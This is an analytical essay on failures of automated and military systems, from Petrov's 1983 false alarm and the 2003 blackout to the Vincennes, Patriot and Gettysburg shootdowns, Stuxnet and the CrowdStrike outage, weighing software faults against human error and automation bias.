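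Petrov gave several reasons for distrusting the alarm. He had learned to expect an American first strike of hundreds of missiles, so an attack with five made no sense to him. The system was new, the report had passed its many levels of verification suspiciously fast, and ground radar detected nothing. Thirty years later, he told an interviewer that he still hadn't been certain. His well-known argument from numbers would have failed at NORAD in 1979, when the false attack was enormous because someone had designed it to look like a real one. Checking against radar worked in both countries, although Soviet radar could not detect missiles beyond the horizon and so was slow to show that the alarm was false.

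Petrov's job was to report, not to launch anything. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Soviet nuclear forces, counts at least three levels of assessment above Petrov's command centre and doubts that a mistaken report would have led directly to war. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, thought that leaders with a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Nobody can settle this, but on either view the computers' only role was to report an apparent attack.

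### An alarm that stopped, 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. In its 2004 final report, a joint US-Canada task force traced the start of the blackout to the part of Ohio where the company FirstEnergy ran the grid.

At 2:14 that afternoon, the alarm program in FirstEnergy's control room stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. The main server failed at 2:41. A backup took over its programs, including the stalled one, and failed thirteen minutes later. The operators got no warning that the alarms had stopped, and a screen with no new alarms normally meant that the grid had no new problems.

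The journalist Kevin Poulsen reported in *Tracking the Blackout Bug* (2004) that the software's maker, GE Energy, found the cause after weeks of searching. It was a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes act at nearly the same moment. Suppose a list holds five alarms and two processes each try to add one. Both read the count and write their alarm in sixth place, so one alarm overwrites the other. Programmers normally prevent this by making one process wait. In GE's program, a coding error let two processes write to the same data at once, and the corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. This is the clearest bug of the cases here because the code stopped the program from raising alarms, which was what it was supposed to do.

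The alarm failure did not cut off anyone's power by itself. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees. All three were carrying less than their rated load, the first less than half. Their power shifted to other lines, and a little after 4:05 another major line tripped and the collapse began to spread. The task force listed four groups of causes. First, FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council had not understood how weak the local system was. Second, FirstEnergy's operators did not recognise that conditions were getting worse; this group includes the alarm failure. Third, FirstEnergy had not trimmed its trees. Fourth, the regional bodies that should have helped could not see the problem clearly, in part because an analyst had forgotten to switch a state estimator back to automatic.

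The bug mattered because there was still time to act. The task force found that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05 would have prevented the wider blackout. Operators are unlikely to take such a drastic step when their screens show nothing wrong.

### A valid flight plan, 2023

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the computer that processes flight plans for NATS, the company that runs most British air traffic control, shut itself down. Aviation News reports an estimated 700,000 affected passengers, 300,000 of whom had their flights cancelled. The flight plan that caused the shutdown was valid. It belonged to an airliner due to cross British airspace, and its route passed two navigation points with the same code. About Manchester names them as Devil's Lake, in North Dakota, and Deauville, in northern France, both coded DVL.

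NATS explained the mechanism in its first report, a week or so after the failure. Each plan reached the computer in two versions, the airline's own and a longer one that listed every point on the route. The program had to cut out the part of the plan that concerned Britain:

1. It used the longer version to find where the flight would enter and leave British airspace.
2. It looked for the same two points in the airline's version, and found the entry point but not the exit. The rules allow an airline to leave the exit out.
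3. It therefore tried the points beyond the exit, one after another, until it came to Deauville and searched for "DVL".
4. The airline's version did contain a DVL, but this was Devil's Lake, thousands of miles before the entry point.

The program now had a British section whose end came before its start. It raised what NATS calls a critical exception, an error from which the software could not safely continue, and stopped. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and stopped too, all within about twenty seconds.

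The repair took hours. According to the final report of an independent panel, quoted by Newswav (2024), a junior engineer on site called a more senior colleague after 34 minutes, and the system could not readily verify the colleague's password remotely. The regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, had appointed the panel and published its findings as the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (UK Civil Aviation Authority, 2024). Haigh (2024), then transport secretary, said the panel had found that several factors contributed and that the same combination was unlikely to recur. The panel addressed its 34 recommendations to airports, airlines and the government as well as to NATS and the regulator (UK Civil Aviation Authority, 2025).

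The program's search treated a code as if it could refer to only one place. If the program was required to process any valid plan, as it presumably was, this was a bug. The shutdown was not a bug, because the designers wanted the program to stop before it gave controllers a doubtful plan. Their mistake was to let one unreadable plan halt the processing of all the others. Airport Technology reports that NATS soon added filters to keep similar plans out and asked the manufacturer for a permanent change to the software.

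### When no line of code is wrong

Each of these verdicts depends on comparing a program with a written requirement, but a trained model may have few written requirements. Most of the specification for the classifier that tells tankers from warships is implicit in its labelled pictures, so when it mislabels a new picture, it may not have violated any written requirement.

A wrong number in a program can be a bug, as the tracker's 2 was, and learned numbers are arguably part of the program too. But while anyone who knows the antenna can say what the tracker's number should have been, nobody can say that of a single number among the millions in a classifier. Each one affects the labels of many pictures, and a change that corrects one label may spoil others.

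The makers could write a statistical requirement instead, but a single mistake would not violate it. Consider a launch detector that may make one false report in a million images, meets this standard exactly and examines one image a second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the average time between false alarms is

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{86{,}400}\approx 11.6\ \text{days}.$$

An officer in Petrov's chair would face a false launch report about every twelve days, from a system that was working as specified.

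A misclassification is therefore not usually a bug in the strict sense. Sometimes the training program may contain a coding error, or the people who labelled the pictures may have ignored their instructions, and both can be corrected in the ordinary way. Among earlier failures, the 1983 false alarm most resembles a typical misclassification, because a detector that could usually tell a launch from other bright spots mistook one of those spots for a launch.

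### Robustness, specification and assurance

Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, sort failures of trained systems differently, using three categories adapted from work by a safety team at the AI company DeepMind. In a failure of robustness, abnormal or unexpected inputs make the system malfunction. In a failure of specification, the system's goal differs subtly from what its designer or operator intended. In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

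Their examples are hypothetical. In one robustness failure, an American missile defence system mistakes a glare over the Bering Strait for launches and fires interceptors, which China mistakes for an attack. In another, an engineer accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed, causing a power company's software to shut down several plants. In a specification failure, a later version of the same software wrecks the turbines while responding to high prices during a heat wave, because nobody programmed it to account for wear. In an assurance failure, ambulance dispatchers do not intervene when a program sends patients to a few overwhelmed hospitals, because its odd decisions have always turned out well before.

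The older failures fit these categories, though not equally well.

| Failure | Cause in the strict sense | Nearest category | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Test data in a live system; no bug shown | Robustness | The program could not tell a simulated attack from a real one |
| NORAD, 1980 | Broken chip and wrong specification | Assurance | NORAD could not see what it was sending |
| Oko, 1983 | Unforeseen input | Robustness | Reflected sunlight resembled a launch |
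| FirstEnergy, 2003 | Bug | Assurance | Operators could not tell that the alarms had stopped |
| NATS, 2023 | Probably a bug, made worse by the rule for shutting down | Robustness | The plan was valid but unusual |

The categories describe how a system misbehaved and give little information about the defect that caused it. A burnt-out chip and a race condition both fall under assurance. This makes the categories less useful to an engineer who has to find the defect, but it helps in comparing old systems with new ones, because the categories apply whether or not the fault was in software.

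Arnold and Toner see a sharper break when it comes to testing. For many older automated systems, they write, engineers could test exhaustively or prove mathematically that the system would stay within bounds, whereas modern AI has too many possible states. This is true of a relay. It is doubtful for the systems in the table. NORAD's computer system had 84 computers and more than ten million instructions, by GAO's count, and nobody had tested every combination of those. Experience in service was no substitute. If a program handles $n$ cases without a failure, and each case has the same independent chance $p$ of causing one, then the largest $p$ that is still plausible at the usual 95 per cent level satisfies

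$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

NATS's software had processed about 15 million plans in five years without this problem. That record could not rule out a failure rate of one in five million, which is one failure every twenty months at the same volume of traffic. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start from the principle that testing alone is not sufficient, and they also apply the principles of classical assurance to machine learning.

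Some remedies also apply to AI systems. The backups at FirstEnergy and NATS ran the same software as the main systems and failed in the same way. The US Department of Defense told Carter that after the June 1980 alarms NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. Two copies of one trained model would also share blind spots, and an independent sensor would be as useful for checking a classifier as it was for checking Oko.

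However, the resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scenario was modelled on past accidents. Arnold and Toner say in their notes that the 1983 alarm inspired the glare over the Bering Strait, and that a false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018 inspired the simulated data. Records of real failures would be a better test, and *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a later report from the same institution, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on hundreds of reported incidents. The scenario also differs from the 1983 case in an important way, since the invented system fires by itself and Oko could only report.

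The table also contains no failure of specification in Arnold and Toner's sense, the category closest to the narrow sense of AI risk. NORAD's test messages had a badly chosen format, but the device that sent them had no objective. These accidents are good evidence that automated systems misread unusual inputs and fail without their operators noticing, but they are not evidence either way about how often trained systems acquire unintended aims.

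## Human error in operating automated systems

People were working alongside the machines in most of the failures described so far, and an inquiry could have attributed several of them to human error. An inquiry that finds human error concludes that someone's act or omission fell short of a standard and made the accident more likely. The standard may be a written procedure or just an opinion of what a competent operator would have done. A finding of human error does not establish guilt. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that to speak of errors was "not necessarily to suggest culpability". The finding also does not rule out faulty equipment, since an accident may require both a bad display and a person who misreads it.

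### Slips, mistakes and misplaced trust

Psychologists distinguish slips from mistakes. In a slip, someone intends the right action but carries out a different one, such as reading out an aircraft's distance when the captain wants its altitude. Someone who makes a mistake does what they intended, but acts on a wrong belief or a bad plan, as when a captain fires on an airliner because he believes it is a fighter. A confirmation prompt on the screen might catch the slip, but it won't catch the mistake, because the captain would confirm the action he intended.

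Some errors start with the display. According to *Machine Failing*, sailors told Navy investigators after the McCain collision that they regularly switched off the touch-screen steering to avoid moving the rudder by accident. Although each accidental touch is one sailor's error, the screen is the better explanation if many trained sailors make the same error on it, and replacing any of them would change very little.

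Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, as happened at FirstEnergy when the alarm program stalled. In an error of commission, they act on a machine's wrong advice. In the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, people reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgment, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. If the machine is a trained model, over-reliance on it can be AI risk in the middle sense, which covers use and misuse, even when an inquiry attributes the failure to human error.

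Investigators can easily mistake reasonable reliance on a computer for automation bias. Suppose an operator working alone identifies 70 aircraft in 100 correctly, and a computer identifies 90. If the operator can't tell which of the computer's answers are wrong, the best policy is to follow it every time and accept ten errors. An investigator who examines one of those errors will find that the operator accepted a wrong answer from the computer. To show bias, the investigator must also show that the operator ignored available evidence against that answer or discounted a known record of failures.

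Accuracy seems to encourage over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. The more accurate machine can still be safer overall. If a machine errs ten times in 100 and its operator catches eight of the errors, two get through. A better machine that errs once in 100 lets only one through, even if its operator has stopped checking.

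### An experiment at West Point

Few researchers have tested automation bias in soldiers. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point an imaginary military task of identifying a target. Each cadet gave an answer, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. Comparing the two answers shows whether the advice had any influence. A cadet who switches from a right answer to a wrong one on the algorithm's advice has trusted it too much, and one who rejects good advice has trusted it too little. The human analyst provides a comparison, because people also defer to other people.

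Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, who had taken part in an identical experiment published in 2024. They found that the cadets were less prone to distortion and that their trust in the algorithm better matched its reliability. The opposite result was also plausible, because officers under pressure to decide quickly might delegate too much to the machine, and most have little technical knowledge of how AI goes wrong. But cadets study AI and military technology, and they have a strong incentive to learn when to distrust a tool they may one day use in combat.

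The result is encouraging but covers a narrow situation. Of the 529 cadets whom the course director emailed, 236 volunteered in return for a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the course's points. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and no lives depended on the answers. The researchers say they cannot prove that military education made the difference. It could also reflect how West Point selects its students, or the fact that the public answered earlier, when people had less experience of AI tools. Cadets filling in a questionnaire are also in a very different position from a crew that has worked with one system for months and has seconds to accept or reject what it displays.

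Kahn and colleagues also offer a historical example of algorithm aversion. They say that in 1988 the combat system of the cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification, but the official report gives a different account.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The Vincennes crew thought they were shooting at an F-14 fighter.

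The ship had Aegis, a system that connects radar, computers, displays and weapons. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, concluded that Aegis had "functioned as designed" and that its recorded data were valid. The recordings show an aircraft that climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it, but they do not show that Aegis had identified it as an airliner. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify a type of aircraft, and that people still had to judge this. An operator had labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. The crew therefore disregarded correct measurements rather than a correct identification, and some of them seem not to have looked at the measurements.

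Their belief that it was an F-14 began with a radio code. Equipment on an aircraft answers a ship's coded challenge automatically. Only military aircraft reply in what the Navy calls Mode II, while civil and military aircraft both use Mode III. The airliner sent a Mode III code throughout, but the officer supervising identification reported a Mode II code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. Fogarty reconstructed how this could happen:

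1. The supervisor selected the airliner on his display as it left Bandar Abbas, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds.
2. The airliner's symbol moved across the display towards the ship. The small region from which his equipment accepted replies did not move with it, because an operator had to move that region by hand.
3. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could answer the challenge.
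4. The supervisor took the reply as coming from the aircraft he had selected.

The supervisor erred, but the equipment made the mistake easy to make, even for a careful person. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for the best way to make the region follow the selected aircraft.

The second false belief was that the aircraft was diving. According to the recordings in the US Department of Defense report, it was climbing, from 11,230 feet at 16 nautical miles from the ship to 12,370 feet at 12 miles and 12,950 feet at 10. During this climb, a petty officer called out on the internal circuit that it was losing height. Several men later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one of these memories to the wreck, which fell through that height 33 seconds after the first missile struck.

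Fogarty thought the petty officer might have read out only the distance, which was falling, and others had taken it for the height, or that he might have confused the two figures on his console. Either would be a slip. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who expects an attack unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. This is closer to a mistake. Ding reports in *Machine Failing* that later studies favoured a simpler explanation, that the displays were awkward and showed too much information.

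The displays made the error hard to notice. The captain and his senior officers watched large screens that could not show an aircraft's height in real time. The height appeared only in a small text readout at each console, with no indication of whether it was rising or falling. To find out, an operator had to remember an earlier figure and compare. At about 380 knots the airliner took 38 seconds to fly from 16 miles away to 12, so its rate of climb was

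$$\frac{12{,}370-11{,}230\ \text{feet}}{38\ \text{seconds}}\approx 30\ \text{feet per second}\approx 1{,}800\ \text{feet per minute}.$$

The crew needed only the sign of the rate, but they had to work it out during a gun battle, while the ship heeled in a hard turn at 30 knots.

Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the mid-1970s for its developer, RCA, had foreseen this problem. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of the system. He pressed for an indicator of how fast altitude was changing, and told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about it. Jaffe remembers the Navy having only one meeting, of a few hours, to comment on the written requirements. Later testing was unlikely to reveal the problem because test crews could work out roughly when a simulated threat would come, from which direction and of what type. As a result, nobody learned how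 well the displays would serve a crew that was surprised.

Another explanation of the diving report concerns track numbers, the labels ships use for aircraft. The Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474. A nearby frigate, the Sides, had entered it as 4131, and Aegis apparently adopted that number automatically. Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, whose reconstruction appears in *Machine Failing*, thought 4474 then passed to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the Vincennes who asked about 4474 would have got the height of that descending aircraft instead of the airliner's.

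Fogarty concluded that no such crossover had occurred, but his wording rules out only two aircraft sharing the number 4131, and Dotterway's theory is about 4474. His timeline gives her theory some support. Operators had the airliner selected as 4474 in the first minute after take-off, and about five minutes later one of them selected 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 nautical miles away. The timeline puts that aircraft at 11,900 feet but does not record whether it was descending, and the operator who selected it was at a different console from the petty officer who reported the dive. The renumbering is therefore a plausible contributor but not an established cause. Ding argues that Aegis should at least have alerted operators when it changed a number.

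The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether the false report of a dive had mattered. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack in the remaining miles. General George Crist, head of the regional command, thought that the last report "may have been pivotal", and pointed out that the captain's air defence adviser could have checked it on the console in front of him. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's own data. The crew of the Sides tracked the same airliner, and their captain judged that it was not a threat, though it was not flying towards his ship and he was not in a gunfight. A finding of human error requires both that the crew of the Vincennes erred, which is beyond reasonable doubt, and that the 290 people would have lived without those errors, which is less certain.

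Time's description of the report's leaked conclusions as blaming the men and not the machines was only partly right. Fogarty recommended no discipline, and when Crist sent the air defence adviser a private letter of censure, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible, for starting the fight at sea and letting an airliner fly into it. *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Carlucci also announced changes to the Aegis displays and psychological testing for their operators.

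By Ding's count, the official report refers nearly 20 times to the operators' level of experience and nine times to the lack of time or the system's complexity. It never names RCA. The investigators did, however, discuss the displays and recommend redesigning the large screens.

The Vincennes shootdown is a poor example of AI risk, even in the broad sense. The ship's Aegis system measured the aircraft's position and height correctly, but the crew misidentified it and decided to fire.

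### The Patriot, 2003

The reverse happened in Iraq fifteen years later, when crews believed a machine that was wrong. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, without casualties. About a week after that a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot. *Machine Failing* counts these as three of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. A quarter is an alarming share, but the sample is small, and the Patriot did not fire in the F-16 incident.

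A Defense Science Board task force reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. Ding reports that the task force found that the system's equipment for telling friend from foe performed poorly, that training exercises had already revealed this, and that nobody had made a robust fix, which left it "puzzled". Tests had also shown that the Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile that homes in on radars. The Army had neither corrected this weakness nor told operators about it in training.

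When real targets are rare, even a small rate of misidentification does great damage. Suppose 10,000 friendly aircraft and ten enemy missiles pass a battery, and the system recognises every missile but mistakes one aircraft in a thousand for one. It then reports 20 missiles, of which

$$\frac{10}{10+10}=50\ \text{per cent}$$

are real. These are invented figures, but a crew who had learned only that the system was right about 99.9 per cent of friendly aircraft would trust its alarms far too much.

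The Patriot crews may have shown automation bias, since Ding describes them as relatively inexperienced and too reliant on automated outputs. But automation bias requires ignoring evidence against the machine, and it's unclear what evidence the crews had. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The equipment meant to identify the aircraft as friendly worked badly. In the case of the F/A-18C, nearby Patriot radars following the same aircraft could create a false missile track, which would be hard for a crew in one battery to recognize.

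The task force recommended giving Patriot operators more involvement and control. Ding doubts that even experienced crews could have reduced the risk much with so little time and information, and he is probably right. The captain of the Vincennes had complete control over whether to fire and accurate data a few feet away, and he still shot down an airliner. More control would help a Patriot crew only if they also had an independent way to check what the system reports.

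The Patriot shootdowns count as AI risk in the broad sense, because the system's classification largely determined what the crew thought they were shooting at. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the system used a trained model, so the shootdowns probably do not count in the middle sense.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American Super Hornet jets that were coming in to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the ships, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for more drones or missiles.

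A year later, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarised the Navy's investigation. It lists too little training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people ready to challenge a doubtful decision. The summary mentions no equipment failure. Brevity alone doesn't explain this, because the same release attributes two other aircraft losses to a failed brake and a malfunctioning damper in the carrier deck's landing gear.

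The full investigation runs to 152 pages. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Marine Corps Times describe a good deal of trouble with the equipment:

- The system for telling friend from foe failed intermittently, sometimes showing old replies and sometimes none. The people on watch that night did not know it was out of order.
- Link 16, the network over which ships and aircraft exchange their positions, had been deteriorating for weeks. It went down for about three hours that evening, and came back more than two hours before the shooting.
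- The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar.

None of this contradicts the summary, because people could have caught each problem and many other failures were purely human. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. Its crew believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets were labelled "unknown". After the first report of possible friendly fire, the officer directing the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

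The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and the identification system were working. This looks like an error of omission, because people took the absence of a friendly reply to mean that no friend was there. Whether it was automation bias depends on who knew about the faults. Other sailors had noticed them for weeks, so the crew as a whole had ample reason to distrust the systems, but the people on watch had not received the warning.

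The software faults went well beyond one ship. On the day of the summary, a Navy officer told reporters that the identification problem existed "across the board", and a more senior officer said the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The Navy did not hide the technical failures, but anyone who read only its summary would conclude that the crew had failed and the equipment had worked.

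The investigators judged the captain's decision "neither responsible nor prudent", but acknowledged that some of the earlier decisions that constrained him were beyond his control. The Navy relieved him about a month after the shootdown. In the same briefing, the senior officer called the contractors' ability to correct the software "very impressive".

### Who absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator takes the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

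Elish's argument depends on how automation divides the work. The machine does the routine part, and the operator supervises and steps in when something unusual happens. By then the operator has little time, may not know what the machine has been doing and may be out of practice. Much of the control has moved to designers, managers and the machine, but courts, journalists and inquiries still look for the person at the controls. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled an aircraft that they suddenly had to fly by hand. Elish objects that "pilot error" leaves out how automation helped create the situation, though she doesn't claim that the pilots flew well.

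The reply is that responsibility goes with authority. A captain can always hold fire, and anyone who has the power to stop a machine and reason to doubt it is responsible for not stopping it, whatever anyone else did wrong. If delegation removed responsibility, commanders could escape blame by delegating more, and a machine cannot be blamed in their place. The Gettysburg investigators made a similar argument when they wrote that the captain had the ability to understand and mitigate both his ship's defective equipment and its crew's poor proficiency. Kahn and colleagues likewise treat over-reliance on a decision aid as human error more than as a property of the technology. They make an exception where procedures require operators to carry out a machine's recommendations without thinking, in which case responsibility presumably moves to whoever wrote the procedures.

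The reply holds only to the extent that the operators' authority is real. A Patriot crew could in principle refuse to fire, but with a minute to decide, identification equipment that others knew to be poor, and training that left out a known weakness, they had no good way to tell when to refuse. Elish's description fits them well. It fits the air defence adviser on the Vincennes less well, since he could have read the correct height at a glance on the console in front of him. The captain of the Gettysburg falls between them. He had weeks to learn about the faults, but on the night itself the people whose job was to inform him did not know about them either.

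A captain and a contractor can both be responsible for the same failure. Elish's objection applies when the operator is blamed instead of anyone else. That happened only in part on the Vincennes, because no crew member lost a post and no censure of a crew member stood. The Gettysburg fits her pattern better, because one captain was removed and the contractors were praised, but it doesn't fit completely. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote when he signed the investigation that he had failed to assess the total risk, according to Marine Corps Times. The full consequences are unknown. The Navy has assured reporters that it held "all the operators involved" to account, The War Zone reports, but it blacked out their names and any penalties, and the assurance covers only operators.

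## Malicious code

Malicious code is software that a person wrote or planted to cause the damage it does. The program is only the means of doing the harm that person intended. The Gettysburg case is different because nobody aboard wanted to shoot down an American jet.

This makes the person's intention the test, so of two identical programs, one can be malicious code and the other a bug. Suppose a line in a power station's control software shuts the turbines down every 1 January. It is a bug if a programmer mishandled the change of year, and malicious code if an employee who expected to lose his job added it for revenge. An investigator can't tell which from the line alone and needs evidence about the person, such as messages, access records or a motive.

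Spanish law grades computer crimes by their purpose. Under an order of the Audiencia Nacional (2025), the Spanish court that handles terrorism cases, damaging data or obstructing a computer system is terrorism only if the offender did it to subvert the constitutional order, to spread terror among the population or for one of a few similar ends. The same damage done for a ransom would normally be an ordinary crime.

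### Persistence, concealment and spread

Malicious programs often copy themselves from machine to machine, evade detection and return after someone deletes them. A program copies itself because its author wrote an instruction to copy, not because it is trying to survive. A chain letter also spreads without any desire to do so, because its text includes an instruction to copy it.

Legitimate software can have much the same properties. The American security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of intrusion. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), part of it loads early in a computer's start-up, so that it is already running when hostile software launches. It works in the core of Windows and takes new instructions from the company over the internet. Many malicious programs fit that description. Falcon differs because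 its makers intend to protect the computer and the computer's owner agreed to have it.

Behaviour that changes when the same result requires a different action would be better evidence of an aim. A program that spreads by one fixed method stops spreading when administrators block that method. If its author listed five methods, it may try all five, but the author still chose them. If the program used a sixth method that nobody had written down, its behaviour would be harder to explain without attributing an aim to the program itself.

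### Sabotage that looked like wear

Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers), became publicly known in 2010. Press accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stuxnet* reports that the antivirus company Symantec and the German researcher Ralph Langner, among others, had determined that the worm was designed to make centrifuges spin out of control, and that it targeted exactly the type and layout Iran used to enrich uranium.

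Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), of the Institute for Science and International Security, reported in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant in late 2009 or early 2010. The plant's engineers could attribute the failures to ordinary breakdowns, because about 10 per cent of these machines broke each year anyway, according to PBS (2011). The saboteurs reportedly exploited this by making the early breakdowns look like small random accidents and varying them to avoid a pattern.

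The number of breakages was harder to hide. The institute estimated that about 2,000 centrifuges had broken at Natanz since 2007, so roughly half of the losses in about four years came in one short period. Albright and colleagues still wrote only that Stuxnet could have been responsible, and PBS noted that it was "not the only candidate". Iranian officials first denied that any software had harmed the centrifuges. President Ahmadinejad then seemed to link the worm to problems with them, but did not say how many it had broken.

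Finding hostile code therefore answers only part of an investigator's question. The code's design showed that somebody wanted to wreck centrifuges, but not which of the 1,000 failures it caused and which were ordinary breakages. A confession of intent from its programmers would not settle that either.

The attacks on Ukraine's power grid were much easier to recognize. Circuit breakers opened without anyone in the control rooms ordering it, which is hard to mistake for worn equipment. In December 2015 intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional companies for several hours, according to American officials, and a year later another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. (The Spanish court order refers to millions of people without power in 2016, far more than the usual accounts support.) In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence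 officers over these and other attacks.

In the 2015 attack, people operated the breakers remotely, while in the 2016 attack a program sent the commands itself. Both attacks fall into the same category under the intention criterion, because the attackers' purpose each time was to cause a blackout.

### A fault that looked like an attack

On 19 July 2024, an update to the security program Falcon crashed Windows computers around the world and kept them from restarting properly. *The July 19th Global IT Outages*, a Congressional Research Service paper, cites Microsoft's estimate that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1 per cent of all those running Windows. So many failures at once could easily have been mistaken for an enemy attack.

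The mistake was that a new kind of detection rule, introduced that February, had 21 fields to compare with activity on the computer, but the program supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every test and every rule that CrowdStrike released had a wildcard in the 21st field, which accepted anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. Then one of the rules in the July update required a real comparison in that field. The program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list into memory it should not have read, and crashed the operating system. A checking program should have stopped the update, but it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

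People knew quickly that this was no attack because CrowdStrike had sent the file itself, knew when it went out and could withdraw it. The company's *Technical Details* gives a window of 78 minutes in which computers could have downloaded the file. On the day of the outage, the American cybersecurity agency CISA published *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024), which relayed the company's statement that the outage was due to its update and "not to malicious cyber activity". At that point the government was repeating the word of an interested party. CrowdStrike's later analysis is more persuasive because it explains why the crashes began when they did and why earlier tests had missed the fault, and because it is embarrassing to the company.

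Falcon contains trained models, but CrowdStrike says the faulty file held behavioural rules "separate and distinct" from its AI detection, and that its engineers wrote rules of this kind. If so, no AI component contributed to the outage, and it was not AI risk in the middle sense. It would count at most in the broad sense, because the owners of these computers had left a program to judge which activity was hostile.

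### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. The Spanish government reported that 15 gigawatts of generation, about 60 per cent of what the country was using, had disappeared within five seconds. Almost at once, top officials and outside experts wondered about a cyberattack (World Economic Forum, 2025). According to FAU (2025), an early review from a German university, the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had ruled out a cyberattack, and the Spanish and Portuguese authorities rejected some media reports that blamed an atmospheric phenomenon.

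José Luis Calama, a judge of the Audiencia Nacional, still opened an investigation the next day. In his order, he described the cause as unknown, listed cyberterrorism as one possibility, and cited the Ukrainian attacks as a precedent. Opening the investigation was reasonable and involved little speculation about the cause, since it let him demand reports from the grid operator, the police and the national cryptology centre within ten days. But a known attack elsewhere makes the next blackout look like an attack too, and readers can't tell from a headline about a sabotage inquiry how little evidence a judge needs to open one.

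The government's own committee concluded after 49 days that there was "no evidence of cyber-incident or cyber-attack as the cause", according to La Moncloa's *The Government of Spain presents the report on the causes* (2025). More than 75 people had examined the operator, the control centres and the power plants. They did find security weaknesses that someone might exploit in future.

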